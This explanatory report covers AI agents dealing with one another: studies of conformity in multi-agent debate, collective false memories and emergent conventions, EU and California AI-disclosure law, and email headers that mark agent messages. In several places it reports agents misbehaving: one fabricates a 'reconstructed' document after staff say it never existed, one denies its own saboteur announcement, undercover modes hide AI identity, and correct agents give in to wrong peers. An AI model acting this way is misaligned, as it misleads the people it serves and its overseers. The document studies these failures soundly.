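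This looks like sycophantic convergence, or agreement by mutual endorsement, but the praise may not have caused the growth. The agents were on holiday and had been invited to brainstorm, which also leads people to pile up ideas. Kozobarich describes a similar result from a more serious task, in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. Although the agents had incentives to make policy, they spent more time debating procedure.

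### Where drift can last

The Mosaic drifted within one conversation, and so does a customer's agent that starts speaking for the seller. This kind of drift can end with the conversation, because an agent that starts a new conversation doesn't see the messages that led to the drift.

Drift lasts longer once it reaches an agent's memory. An agent that saves a mistaken conclusion brings it into conversations with people who had no part in reaching it, as the Village agents did with the Heifer claim.

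A channel's customs can also drift. Newcomers who have no record of the earlier conversations adopt the changed customs because everyone else already follows them. Some of the changed expectations in code review may be customs of this kind.

### How often a correct agent gives way

The most detailed measurements of drift within a conversation come from Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open-weight models on questions from MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (427 hard multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (4,326 factual questions without answer options).

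Each model first answered alone. The researchers then repeated the question and added that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one:

| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
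| Four wrong peers, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The first row is closest to an exchange between two agents. Claims of certainty made the peers less persuasive, while a short reason helped them slightly.

Lucky guesses inflate the multiple-choice figures, because a model is more easily talked out of an answer it guessed. On GPQA, guesses could account for up to 57% of the correct answers. When the researchers counted only the correct answers that a model had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. On MMLU, four wrong peers overturned between 1.8% and 83.7% of correct answers, depending on the model. More knowledgeable models changed fewer of their correct answers, but larger models did no better than smaller ones.

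Models are sometimes right to give way to their peers. On their own, they got only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions right, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. Hussain and Nielbo also showed models the answers of four correct peers on questions the models had got wrong. The models switched to the right answer 59.6% of the time on MMLU and 94.3% on SimpleQA.

Prompts that made models stick to their answers also made them harder to correct. The strongest published prompt, which asks the model to reflect, raised the share of correct answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but cut the share of mistakes corrected by 15.3. Both measures improved only when models worked through the question before answering, and only in subjects, such as mathematics, where they could derive the answer. The gains there were 7.2 and 9.6 points, respectively.

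The traveller's agent in the Lisbon example can't work out by reasoning alone whether the hotel has one room left. It would need a source outside the conversation, such as another booking site. Hussain and Nielbo expect a lookup tool to help in such cases but have not tested one. The peers in their study were also scripted, so they couldn't respond to objections.

### When the other agents can argue back

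In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), two or three agents debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds, reading each other's explanations before answering again. The agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or a mixture. For questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, the researchers counted a collapse whenever the debate ended with at least one agent wrong. On everyday questions, the collapse rate was 86% for two Llama agents and 49% for three.

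The 86% also counts debates that ended in continued disagreement as collapses, so it is not the rate at which correct agents gave in. Accuracy across all the questions fell only slightly, from 85.0% for one agent alone to 83.7% for the two Llama agents. On a harder set, a group of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0%, well above the 66.5% of the better model alone.

Yao and colleagues attribute the collapses largely to sycophancy. They had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent merely echoed the others, and agents that scored higher also abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). But the two measures partly overlap, because the scoring instructions listed as a sign of sycophancy changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), prompts that offered debaters a payoff for correct answers did not reduce the number of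 changes from right to wrong. The models may have found some of the wrong arguments convincing.

An agent that agrees may still retain its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that between 8% and 90% of agents gave in to a majority, depending on the model, and that some of the agents that gave in still represented their original premise internally.

### Agents that resisted the group

Other experiments found less conformity. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when they answered at once and 6.7% when they reasoned first. People in a well-known study conformed in 32% of cases, but the comparison is rough because the models also answered many other kinds of question.

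The models conformed more when the peers were labelled as AI assistants (17.4%) than as humans (11.8%). The rate for humans did not differ reliably from the rate without labels, and Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may already assume unlabelled participants are people. If so, telling an agent that its counterpart is an AI could make it slightly easier to sway. This may not carry over to an exchange with a hotel's agent, because the study's instructions described the AI participants as "like you", and a hotel's agent doesn't have six others agreeing with it.

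Newer models also resist some kinds of pressure. All the frontier models tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed to some extent, but hardly at all when the group's answer was far from their own. Ten peers often swayed them no more than five did. The paper concludes that a series of small, plausible steps would move a model more easily than a large crowd with an implausible answer. The Mosaic grew by such steps, and an agent might well have objected if another had proposed the finished plan at the start.

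### False memories in a group

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false agreement lasts once it is in an agent's memory. They compare this kind of agreement to the Mandela effect, named after many people's false memory of Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

The researchers gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Other agents then argued for a plausible wrong answer with invented evidence. In one test, the model answered again in the same conversation. In another, the software condensed the conversation into a summary of beliefs, and the model answered alone with that summary in its prompt. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, for five of the models:

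| Model | Same conversation | With the saved summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

GPT-5 recovered almost completely, Haiku hardly recovered, and Llama got worse. Any wrong answer counted, not just the one the group had argued for, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The "memory" was only text in a prompt, but the Village agents' memory files work the same way, so the result is relevant to agents that keep notes.

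Instructions could help a model resist the group. When the researchers told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer before considering the group's, the share of correct answers it lost in the same conversation fell from 46.0% to 17.8%. Training also helped, but a Llama model trained only to resist the group rejected good advice too. Even when other agents gave the right answer, it missed 38.5% of the questions it had known the answers to. Adding examples of good advice to the training reduced this to 1.1%.

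AI Digest reports that on 28 August 2025, staff told the agents in the Village that a sheet they were asking about "never existed". o3 then created a "reconstructed" version for the group to fill in from memory. Kozobarich describes what is probably the same episode, in which the agents searched for a document for a day and took the staff's correction as gaslighting, although their logs proved only that they had searched for it.

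A group can also lose confidence in a true record. In a game in which some Village agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs. But some agents couldn't find the message, and the one that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

### How a group settles on one name

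A channel's customs involve many agents that meet in changing pairs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how such customs form with a naming game:

1. The software picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter from the same list of ten, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
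4. The software records both choices and the points in each agent's memory, which holds its last five encounters and goes into its next prompt.

The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds with one partner, "Player 2", so the agents don't know that they belong to a group or that their partner keeps changing. They also get no reward for agreeing as a group.

Matches are rare at first, since two agents choosing at random from ten letters will agree one time in ten. But an agent nearly always repeats its letter after a match, and usually switches to its partner's letter after a mismatch. Once a letter becomes slightly more common by chance, the agents using it match more often and tend to keep it, and other agents encounter it more often. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while groups running on Llama 2 took longer. Groups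 of 200 agents also reached agreement.

### A preference that no single agent had

The researchers also ran the game with only two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, and chance could easily explain the difference from 50%. But all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose agents A and C start with Q, while B and D start with M. A meets B and C meets D, so nobody gets a match, and all four switch letters. Then A meets D and C meets B, and again nobody gets a match. The last column gives the chance, as Flint Ashery and colleagues measured it for Llama 3.1, that an agent with this history chooses M next:

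| Agent | First round: own letter, partner's | Second round: own letter, partner's | Chance of M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q, M | M, Q | 55% |
| B | M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| C | Q, M | M, Q | 55% |
| D | M, Q | Q, M | 85% |

Two agents have used each letter in each round, so the group's history doesn't favour either. B's history is A's with the letters swapped, so a model that treated the letters alike would give B a 45% chance of choosing M, the same as A's chance of choosing Q. Llama 3.1 gives B an 85% chance, which raises the group's average chance of choosing M to 70%. All four agents will choose M about 22% of the time and Q only about 0.5% of the time. Later encounters reinforce M's lead.

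A preference too small to detect in single agents could also have grown this way. The Llama 3 results are stronger evidence against that explanation, because its agents chose Q slightly more often at first (2,565 times in 5,000) and all 40 groups still settled on M. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker, because chance could produce its split of 26 groups for M and 14 for Q. A developer who tested Llama agents only one at a time would have missed the group's preference.

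### How a few stubborn agents can change the custom

In the last experiment, the whole group already used one letter, and the researchers made some of the agents always choose the other. The table shows how many stubborn agents it took to convert the rest:

| Model | Group size | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
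| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

With five stubborn agents in a group of 24, each of the other agents meets a stubborn one in about 22% of its encounters. On average, at least one of the five encounters in its memory is therefore a failure, which gives it a reason to try the other letter. When two such agents meet and both try it, they match and are likely to keep it.

The number of stubborn agents needed to change a group's convention depends on the model and the letter. One in 48 was enough to switch a Llama 3 group from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any. But turning a Llama 2 group away from M took a majority, 16 of 24. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%.

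Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents create these conventions themselves. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, so the agents may be reproducing published results from their training data.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked assumed it had only one partner. If agents stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. The models' knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups switch from Q to M.

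The reply is convincing about which letter wins, but less so about whether agreement is spontaneous, since the agents earn points for matching and have learned that repeating a success is wise. This dispute matters less to someone running a real channel, because agents there would have the same training.

### What carries over to strangers

None of these agents was disguised as a person, and they had more in common than agents for different principals usually do. The debaters worked on the same question, and players in the naming game both gained from a match. By contrast, the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent want different prices, and they may exchange four emails and have no further contact. Without memory or preferences, the agents in the naming game would keep matching one time in ten.

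Shared training can partly replace shared memory. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A from the start, so two agents running on that model would often agree even if they had never interacted. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents on the same model sent each other numbers with no assigned meaning before playing a game. The agents favoured a small set of numbers, often taken from the game's payoffs, and usually used fewer of them when they played repeatedly. The effect on cooperation differed from model to model, so shared habits may not lead to predictably better or worse deals between agents that are new to each other.

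Written records could also pass conventions on, since an agent can read a project's old review threads before it posts. But agents may not do this in practice. Kozobarich found that the Village agents rarely went back to the guides and histories they wrote.

Conventions may spread more dependably through a product's default settings. A review agent that always posts the same kind of summary, however others respond, is much like a stubborn agent in the naming game, and the people and agents around it may adapt to it. Researchers could test this by checking whether other participants' comments become more like the product's after a project installs it, and whether the same change occurs in similar projects that never install it.

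## Laws that require a machine to say what it is

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. It has applied since 2 August 2026. California has had a narrower rule since 2019. Both laws protect the person who receives a message, so they are hard to apply to an email that only another agent reads. Agents might also come to identify themselves by custom if a few widely used products did so by default.

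### Who must tell whom in Europe

The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. The provider must design the system so that "natural persons" (humans, not companies) learn that they are interacting with AI. A business that only uses the system has no such duty, as Duquin and Fernhout, lawyers at Stibbe, stress in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*. If the Lisbon hotel rents its booking agent, the software company has to build in the notice, but if the hotel had the agent made and runs it under its own name, the hotel is the provider.

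Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, the article's duty applies if an AI system communicates directly with a natural person and information passes in both directions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

Each condition exempts some communications. A traditional out-of-office message doesn't use AI, so a European charity would not have to label a fixed automatic refusal like the one Heifer may have sent. An email that a person has properly reviewed and sent is not direct communication by the AI. Calls between machines are also exempt if their output is not intended to reach a person.

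The guidelines apply the duty to agents that can deal with people while carrying out a task, such as booking, correspondence or negotiation. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people, the agent must identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including one who represents a company.

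Some of this goes further than the Act. Duquin and Fernhout point out that the Act covers systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", a narrower group than systems capable of doing so. Article 50(1) also requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI, not whom it works for. A court could therefore uphold the basic duty and reject either addition.

### When no notice is needed

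The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission wants to limit this to cases with "almost no doubt left", because people increasingly struggle to tell machines from humans. One example it gives is a code review chatbot that only professional developers can use.

A review agent inside a company's private project would probably qualify, but a coding agent that posts "Good catch, thanks" from a contributor's account on a public project probably wouldn't, because maintainers there have good reason to expect a person. The guidelines also apply the duty to coding agents that can deal directly with people. Claude Code's undercover mode would be hard to reconcile with this reading if it extended from commit messages to conversations with European maintainers.

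Under the guidelines, a label at the top of an email is enough. A line in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a watermark that only software can detect is not enough on its own. The agent must also say what it is whenever someone asks.

### Dates and fines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and postponed some of its duties, but not this one. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the delay within Article 50 affects only paragraph 2, the separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that paragraph, so both duties now apply in full.

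Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. A hotel with a turnover of €2 million that built its own agent could be fined at most €60,000.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, but someone who never suspects they are dealing with an AI agent has no reason to complain.

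### California's narrower rule

California's law took effect on 1 July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The person using the bot has the duty to disclose it, and online platforms are exempt.

California's *Business and Professions Code § 17941* (2018) prohibits using an undisclosed bot only when the user intends to mislead another person in California about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also aim to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote. A clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the user from liability.

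Suppose a hotel has its AI agent sign emails as "Maria at the front desk". The signature is good evidence that the hotel intends to mislead guests about who is writing. But if the room and the price are as described, the hotel can argue that it did not deceive them about the content. The case against it would be stronger if "Maria" claimed to have slept in the room and loved the view.

In 2025 legislators tried to remove these limits. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required a bot to identify itself in its first message, answer truthfully when a person asked whether it was a bot, and never try to mislead anyone about this. These duties would have applied even without a sale or an intent to deceive, and each violation could have cost $1,000. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, but it stalled in the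 Senate on 29 August 2025. The 2019 rule therefore remains unamended.

The part of the bill about answering questions would have been little help when two agents each mistook the other for a person, because neither would have had a reason to ask whether the other was a machine. A developer could program an agent to ask every counterpart, but it's unclear whether a question from software would have counted as a query "from a person".

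### Laws with a different trigger

Other California laws apply only to certain kinds of product or sender. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reports that SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires chatbots capable of forming relationships with users to notify them that the software isn't human. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A hotel's booking agent would hardly count as such a chatbot. If the traveller used a companion chatbot to make the booking, it would have to notify her, as its user, but not the hotel.

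State agencies have a stricter rule. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 2412* (2026), they must include a disclaimer when they use generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services or benefits. This applies even if no one asks or intends to deceive.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In*, California's SB 1000, signed in 2026, extends the state's AI Transparency Act to smaller generative AI systems and puts more weight on disclosures embedded in the content than on visible ones. An agent that checks for an embedded label could use it, but a person reading the same content might never notice it.

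### The Lisbon booking under both laws

Suppose the traveller lives in California, so both laws could apply. The hotel's agent emails her agent an offer, the agents agree on €145, and neither she nor the hotel's manager reads the thread until the room is booked. In the table, "settled" means the answer follows from the wording of the law, and "interpretation" means it depends on non-binding guidance or on a disputable reading of the text.

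| Question | EU AI Act | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| Must the hotel's agent identify itself? | Yes, because it is built to write to guests (settled) | Only if the hotel intends to deceive (settled) |
| Do the emails address the traveller while only her agent reads them? | Probably (interpretation) | Probably, if private email counts as online (interpretation) |
| Does a notice that only software reads inform her? | Probably not (interpretation) | No, but it may still protect the hotel (interpretation) |
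| Does the traveller owe the hotel a notice? | No, if she only uses the agent (settled) | No, because the hotel is not in California (settled) |
| Does the provider of her agent have to build one in? | Yes, for any hotel staff who may read the emails (interpretation) | No, because the law applies to a bot's user (settled) |

The European duty concerns how the hotel's agent is designed, so it still applies when a guest uses an agent. The exemption for calls between machines is unlikely to apply, because the hotel's emails go to the guest's inbox and she is supposed to be able to read them. If the two agents had agreed on the same room through a booking connection whose messages no person was meant to see, the exemption would probably apply. Two businesses could therefore avoid the duty by making the same deal over a dedicated connection instead of email.

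The timing of the notice to the traveller is less clear. The Act requires a notice by the first interaction. If her first interaction is reading the thread after the booking, a label at the top is technically on time. But the European Commission says the duty exists to help people make informed decisions, and this label would reach her only after she had spent the money.

Her agent could solve this by passing the notice on to her before it pays. The guidelines tell agents to identify themselves to their own principals at key steps such as authorisation, including when they rely on another AI's output, but they don't clearly say her agent must tell her what kind of counterpart it has been dealing with.

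Article 50 contains no rule that telling a traveller's AI agent counts as telling the traveller. A hotel might argue that the two are equivalent, since many legal systems treat notice to a human representative, such as a lawyer, as notice to the client. However, an AI agent is not a person in law.

The hotel's position is easier under California's law, which requires a notice to be easy to see and "reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot is writing to. The test is how the hotel wrote the notice, so a plain notice in the first line would probably protect the hotel even if the traveller never saw it.

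The law may not cover the thread, because its definition of "online" refers to public-facing websites and applications. Assembly Bill 410 would have kept that definition. A private inbox doesn't clearly meet it, although the traveller may open the inbox through a public website.

In Europe, the traveller is at most a deployer, and Article 50(1) gives deployers no duty. If she had written the agent herself, she might count as its provider. On the Commission's reading, the company that sells the agent has to consider the receptionists the agent may write to. It owes nothing to the hotel as a company or to the hotel's software.

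In California, by contrast, "person" in the bot law includes companies and other legal entities, according to an analysis by a committee of the California Assembly. If the hotel were in Sacramento, it could be the person deceived even if no employee had read the emails. But someone would have to show that the traveller intended the deception, and an agent can invent things without being asked, as Alé's agent did in Anthropic's office market when it apologised for being busy with a move.

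A newer California law, AB 316, prevents people who develop or use AI from defending themselves in civil cases by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law would stop the traveller from simply blaming her agent. It probably wouldn't prove that she intended to mislead the hotel, because it only removes a defence.

### Why people stay silent

Even where the law requires a notice, a sender may have a reason to leave it out. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, investors' trust in a company that used it in advertising by 18%, and clients' trust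 in a graphic designer by 20%.

In the grading experiment, the professor disclosed help from AI, disclosed help from a human teaching assistant, or said nothing about help, according to Glessmer's (2025) notes on the paper. The comparison with a teaching assistant matters because students might object to any professor who leaves the grading to someone else.

EGADE Business School's article about the research, *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, reports that describing AI as just a tool did not prevent the loss of trust.

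Disclosing AI use can lower trust because of what people expect from human work. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, reports an analysis of written interviews and an experiment with short invented scenarios. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic, and so lowered trust. The researchers warn that this can encourage people to hide their AI use and penalise those who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good.

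These findings don't transfer directly to agents, because the participants mostly judged people who had used AI. A hotel's agent that introduces itself as software isn't claiming to be a committed receptionist. Glessmer notes that people who disclosed AI use were trusted even less than an AI working on its own. An agent that discloses what it is may therefore lose less trust than an employee who admits to using AI. But it may still lose money, as the players labelled "AI" did in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment.

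*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail news articles gave about their use of AI and found that only some disclosures reduced readers' trust. A short line in an email may therefore be safer than a long explanation, although news readers, unlike someone renting a room by email, aren't deciding whether to pay the author.

### When silence is discovered

People who use AI at work seem to lose more trust when they are found out than when they disclose it themselves, according to *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, a University of Arizona article on research by Schilke and Reimann.

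*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. When the messages disclosed at the start that AI had written them, readers found them less credible and retained 17% less information, but the institution kept its credibility. Readers who learned about the AI only afterwards had not suspected it, and they then found the source much less trustworthy.

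A sender who cares only about trust will weigh the size of the two losses against the chance of discovery. Let *D* be the loss from disclosing, *E* the larger loss from being exposed, and *q* the chance of exposure. Staying silent costs *q* × *E* on average, so it is the cheaper choice whenever

*q* < *D* / *E*

If exposure is twice as damaging as disclosure, staying silent does less damage on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. Long's readers didn't suspect AI in well-written messages, and in the Lisbon thread nobody reads the emails before the deal is done. The risk of exposure therefore does least to encourage disclosure in disguised exchanges, where a notice is most needed.

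A fine makes exposure more damaging, but it has the same weakness, because an authority must first discover the agent. The European rule has an advantage because it applies to the provider's design, so an authority can test one product and find a missing notice that affects thousands of conversations. If competing providers must also include a notice, the provider has less to lose from it than each hotel does.

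### Whether agents should be told as well

Neither law requires anyone to tell software that it is dealing with a machine. A legislature could change this by making agents identify themselves in every first message, whether a person or a machine reads it. The strongest reason to do so is that the other agent may be the only reader that can still act on the information. Once told, the traveller's agent could consult her before paying, compare more hotels, or stop replying to thank-you notes.

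Such a rule would also be easy to follow, because the sender wouldn't have to work out whether a person will read the email, which it usually can't tell. If more people leave their inboxes to agents, a duty owed only to human readers will protect fewer exchanges. On the Commission's reading, European providers already have to include a notice in most emails of this kind, so the extra burden would be small. A wider duty could still do some harm, since some models leak more personal data when the recipient is described as an agent.

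A more serious objection is that people also use AI to help with ordinary writing. A receptionist might decide on an offer, write it in Portuguese and have a model translate it into English. If any help from AI required a label, she would risk the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured, even though she made every decision. Labels would also appear on so many emails that readers would stop noticing them. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and wants notices to be proportionate.

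The wording of a disclosure law can easily cover people who use AI to draft their messages. California's failed bill defined bots to include automated accounts whose posts were substantially all the output of generative AI. Someone who had a model draft all her emails but sent each one herself might have had to argue about whether her account was "automated".

A rule based on who decides to send the message, rather than who wrote the words, would exempt the receptionist but still cover the hotel's agent. The Commission's guidelines are close to such a rule, because they exempt messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent. They don't exempt messages just because a person could have stepped in. Duquin and Fernhout add that a person can't avoid the duty by copying and pasting whatever the AI suggests.

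This still leaves open the case of the manager who approves 200 drafts a day with one click each. At three seconds per draft, she would finish in ten minutes, too fast to check many dates or prices. An authority could look for this pattern in the hotel's software logs, but the traveller and her agent would see only the email, which a person had in some sense sent.

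## Technical signs that a message comes from an agent

Email had a way to mark automatic messages long before AI agents existed. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), also known as RFC 3834, defined a header field called Auto-Submitted. A header field is a line of information that travels with an email but is normally hidden by mail programs. The document was meant to stop out-of-office notices and other automatic replies from triggering each other.

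### Two responders, with and without the header

The Auto-Submitted field has three standard values. "Auto-replied" marks an automatic answer to another message, "auto-generated" marks other automatic mail, such as a nightly report, and "no" marks mail from a person. People don't need to add the field. Automatic responders should not answer a message if the field has any value other than "no".

Suppose the traveller writes to the Lisbon hotel herself, then leaves for a week and switches on an out-of-office notice. The hotel has a simple program that confirms every email it receives. Without the header, this happens:

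1. The traveller emails the hotel.
2. The hotel's program replies, "We have received your message."
3. The traveller's program replies, "I am away until Monday."
4. The hotel's program treats this as a new message and goes back to step 2.

With the header, the hotel's program marks its reply in step 2 as "auto-replied". The traveller's program detects the mark and sends nothing, so the exchange ends after one automatic message.

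Marking a message as automatic works only if the sending program sets the mark and the receiving program obeys it. GitLab's *Mail loop with Microsoft Graph for outgoing and incoming mail* reports a loop in which the receiving program did not obey the mark. GitLab, a platform for hosting code, was using one mailbox to send and receive mail. In a test, it received a message marked "auto-generated" and answered with a rejection notice. It then rejected its own notices about once a minute, adding "[Rejected]" to the subject each time.

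Moore also recommends two safeguards that don't need the header. An out-of-office program should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the default. An automatic reply can have an empty return address, so other automatic responders have nowhere to send an answer. Neither safeguard suits a booking agent, which may have to answer a guest's second question within minutes and needs to receive the guest's reply.

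### Why an honest header could stop a booking

Moore's definitions fit AI agents surprisingly well because they cover software that analyses the mail sent to one address and chooses its response accordingly. The hotel's agent does this, so it should mark its offer of a room as "auto-replied". But if the traveller's agent follows the same recommendations, it should not answer a marked message, which leaves the booking unfinished.

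The recommendations allow exceptions, and Moore mentions email services that accept requests from other programs. But the hotel's developer can't tell which counterparts will make an exception, so leaving out the header is safer for business.

The Auto-Submitted header indicates both that a message was sent automatically and that it should not get an automatic reply. In 2004 these nearly always went together, but an agent negotiating the price of a room sends messages automatically and needs replies. Adding a new value such as "agent" would not help much, because existing software withholds automatic replies for every value except "no". A separate header for identity would avoid the problem.

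### What email agents do now

Some agents check for the header, but this doesn't catch every automatic message. *Auto-reply detection* (Algor and Belyea, 2026) describes the problem at Ada, a company whose AI agents answer customer-service email. The agents were replying to out-of-office notices, confirmations and advertising, and some of the resulting loops lasted thousands of turns. Ada already checked headers, but email programs don't all use the same ones, so some notices got through.

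Ada now has the model decide whether a message is automatic and send no reply when it detects one. The model can use the whole conversation, which helps it notice when an exchange is repeating itself, but Ada can't guarantee that the model checks every message. A separate check before the model runs would cover every message, but only one at a time, without the rest of the conversation.

The system detects about 8,000 automatic messages a week. Ada sorts them into the types it often found in its customers' conversations, one of which is another AI agent. That category is some of the best evidence that agents working for different principals already encounter each other by email. But Algor and Belyea don't report how many of the 8,000 come from agents, or how many automatic messages the model misses.

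Tools for building email agents also do more to recognise the Auto-Submitted header than to set it. Cloudflare's developer guide *Email agent* offers a function that checks for it and two related headers. Developers have to add this check themselves, and the guide's opening example replies to every email without it. Cloudflare's software adds fields with the agent's name and ID to outgoing mail so that replies reach the right agent. A recipient could also use these fields to recognise that a message came from an agent.

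Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, tells developers to keep agents from answering messages marked as automatic. Its software passes on the headers that carry these marks only if the developer asks for them, and some mail systems may not preserve the marks. Nylas also publishes a recipe for an agent that sends email from its user's own mailbox without review. The sample code limits the agent to 50 messages an hour and 200 a day, restricts whom it can write to, and includes an off switch. The code doesn't check for the Auto-Submitted header or set it, and it adds no notice that an agent wrote the message.

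Software simpler than an AI agent may also leave out the Auto-Submitted header, which marks an email as automatic. In *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*, Bengfort asked the developers of Django, a website framework, to add the header because nearly all the email Django sends is automatic.

### A header that names a responsible person

*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), by two Google employees, proposes an email header that identifies an agent without discouraging a reply. An agent's email would include a line such as "Agent-of: traveller@example.com", with the address of the person responsible for the agent. If that agent creates another, the new agent should carry the same information. A second, machine-readable field could describe more complicated arrangements.

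The proposal relies on DKIM, an existing system in which the sender's mail domain signs an email with a private key. The receiving mail software fetches the matching public key from the domain's public records and checks that nobody has changed the signed parts. It must also check that the responsible person's address belongs to the domain that signed, so that a dishonest agent at one company can't name an innocent person at another.

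However, millions of people may share a domain such as gmail.com. The check shows that the provider signed the header, but the recipient still depends on the provider to stop one user from naming another. The rule also hinders honest services. If the traveller has a Gmail address and her agent sends from a booking company's domain, the domains don't match and the hotel can't rely on her address.

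Chuang and Gustafsson describe the header as only a claim by the sender. An agent posing as a person can leave it out.

### Bot accounts, trailers and a step in a browser

Code platforms have more visible signs. GitHub puts a bot label beside posts from accounts registered as software. Contributors can't create the label by typing it, and other automated tools can filter posts by it. But an agent that posts with its user's credentials gets no label.

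A commit trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as one that credits Claude as co-author. It stays with the commit when someone copies the project, but is lost if they paste only the code. Anyone can type or delete it, and Claude Code's undercover mode leaves it out. Researchers who counted AI reviews on GitHub excluded 38% of candidate pull requests, mostly because they lacked a trailer or similar signature.

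Maintainers can act on a trailer without rejecting the code. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how the maintainers of AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, used trailers to identify pull requests by Claude. The requests showed little knowledge of the project, so the maintainers added a file of instructions for Claude to read. They later moved the instructions to a file that other agents also read.

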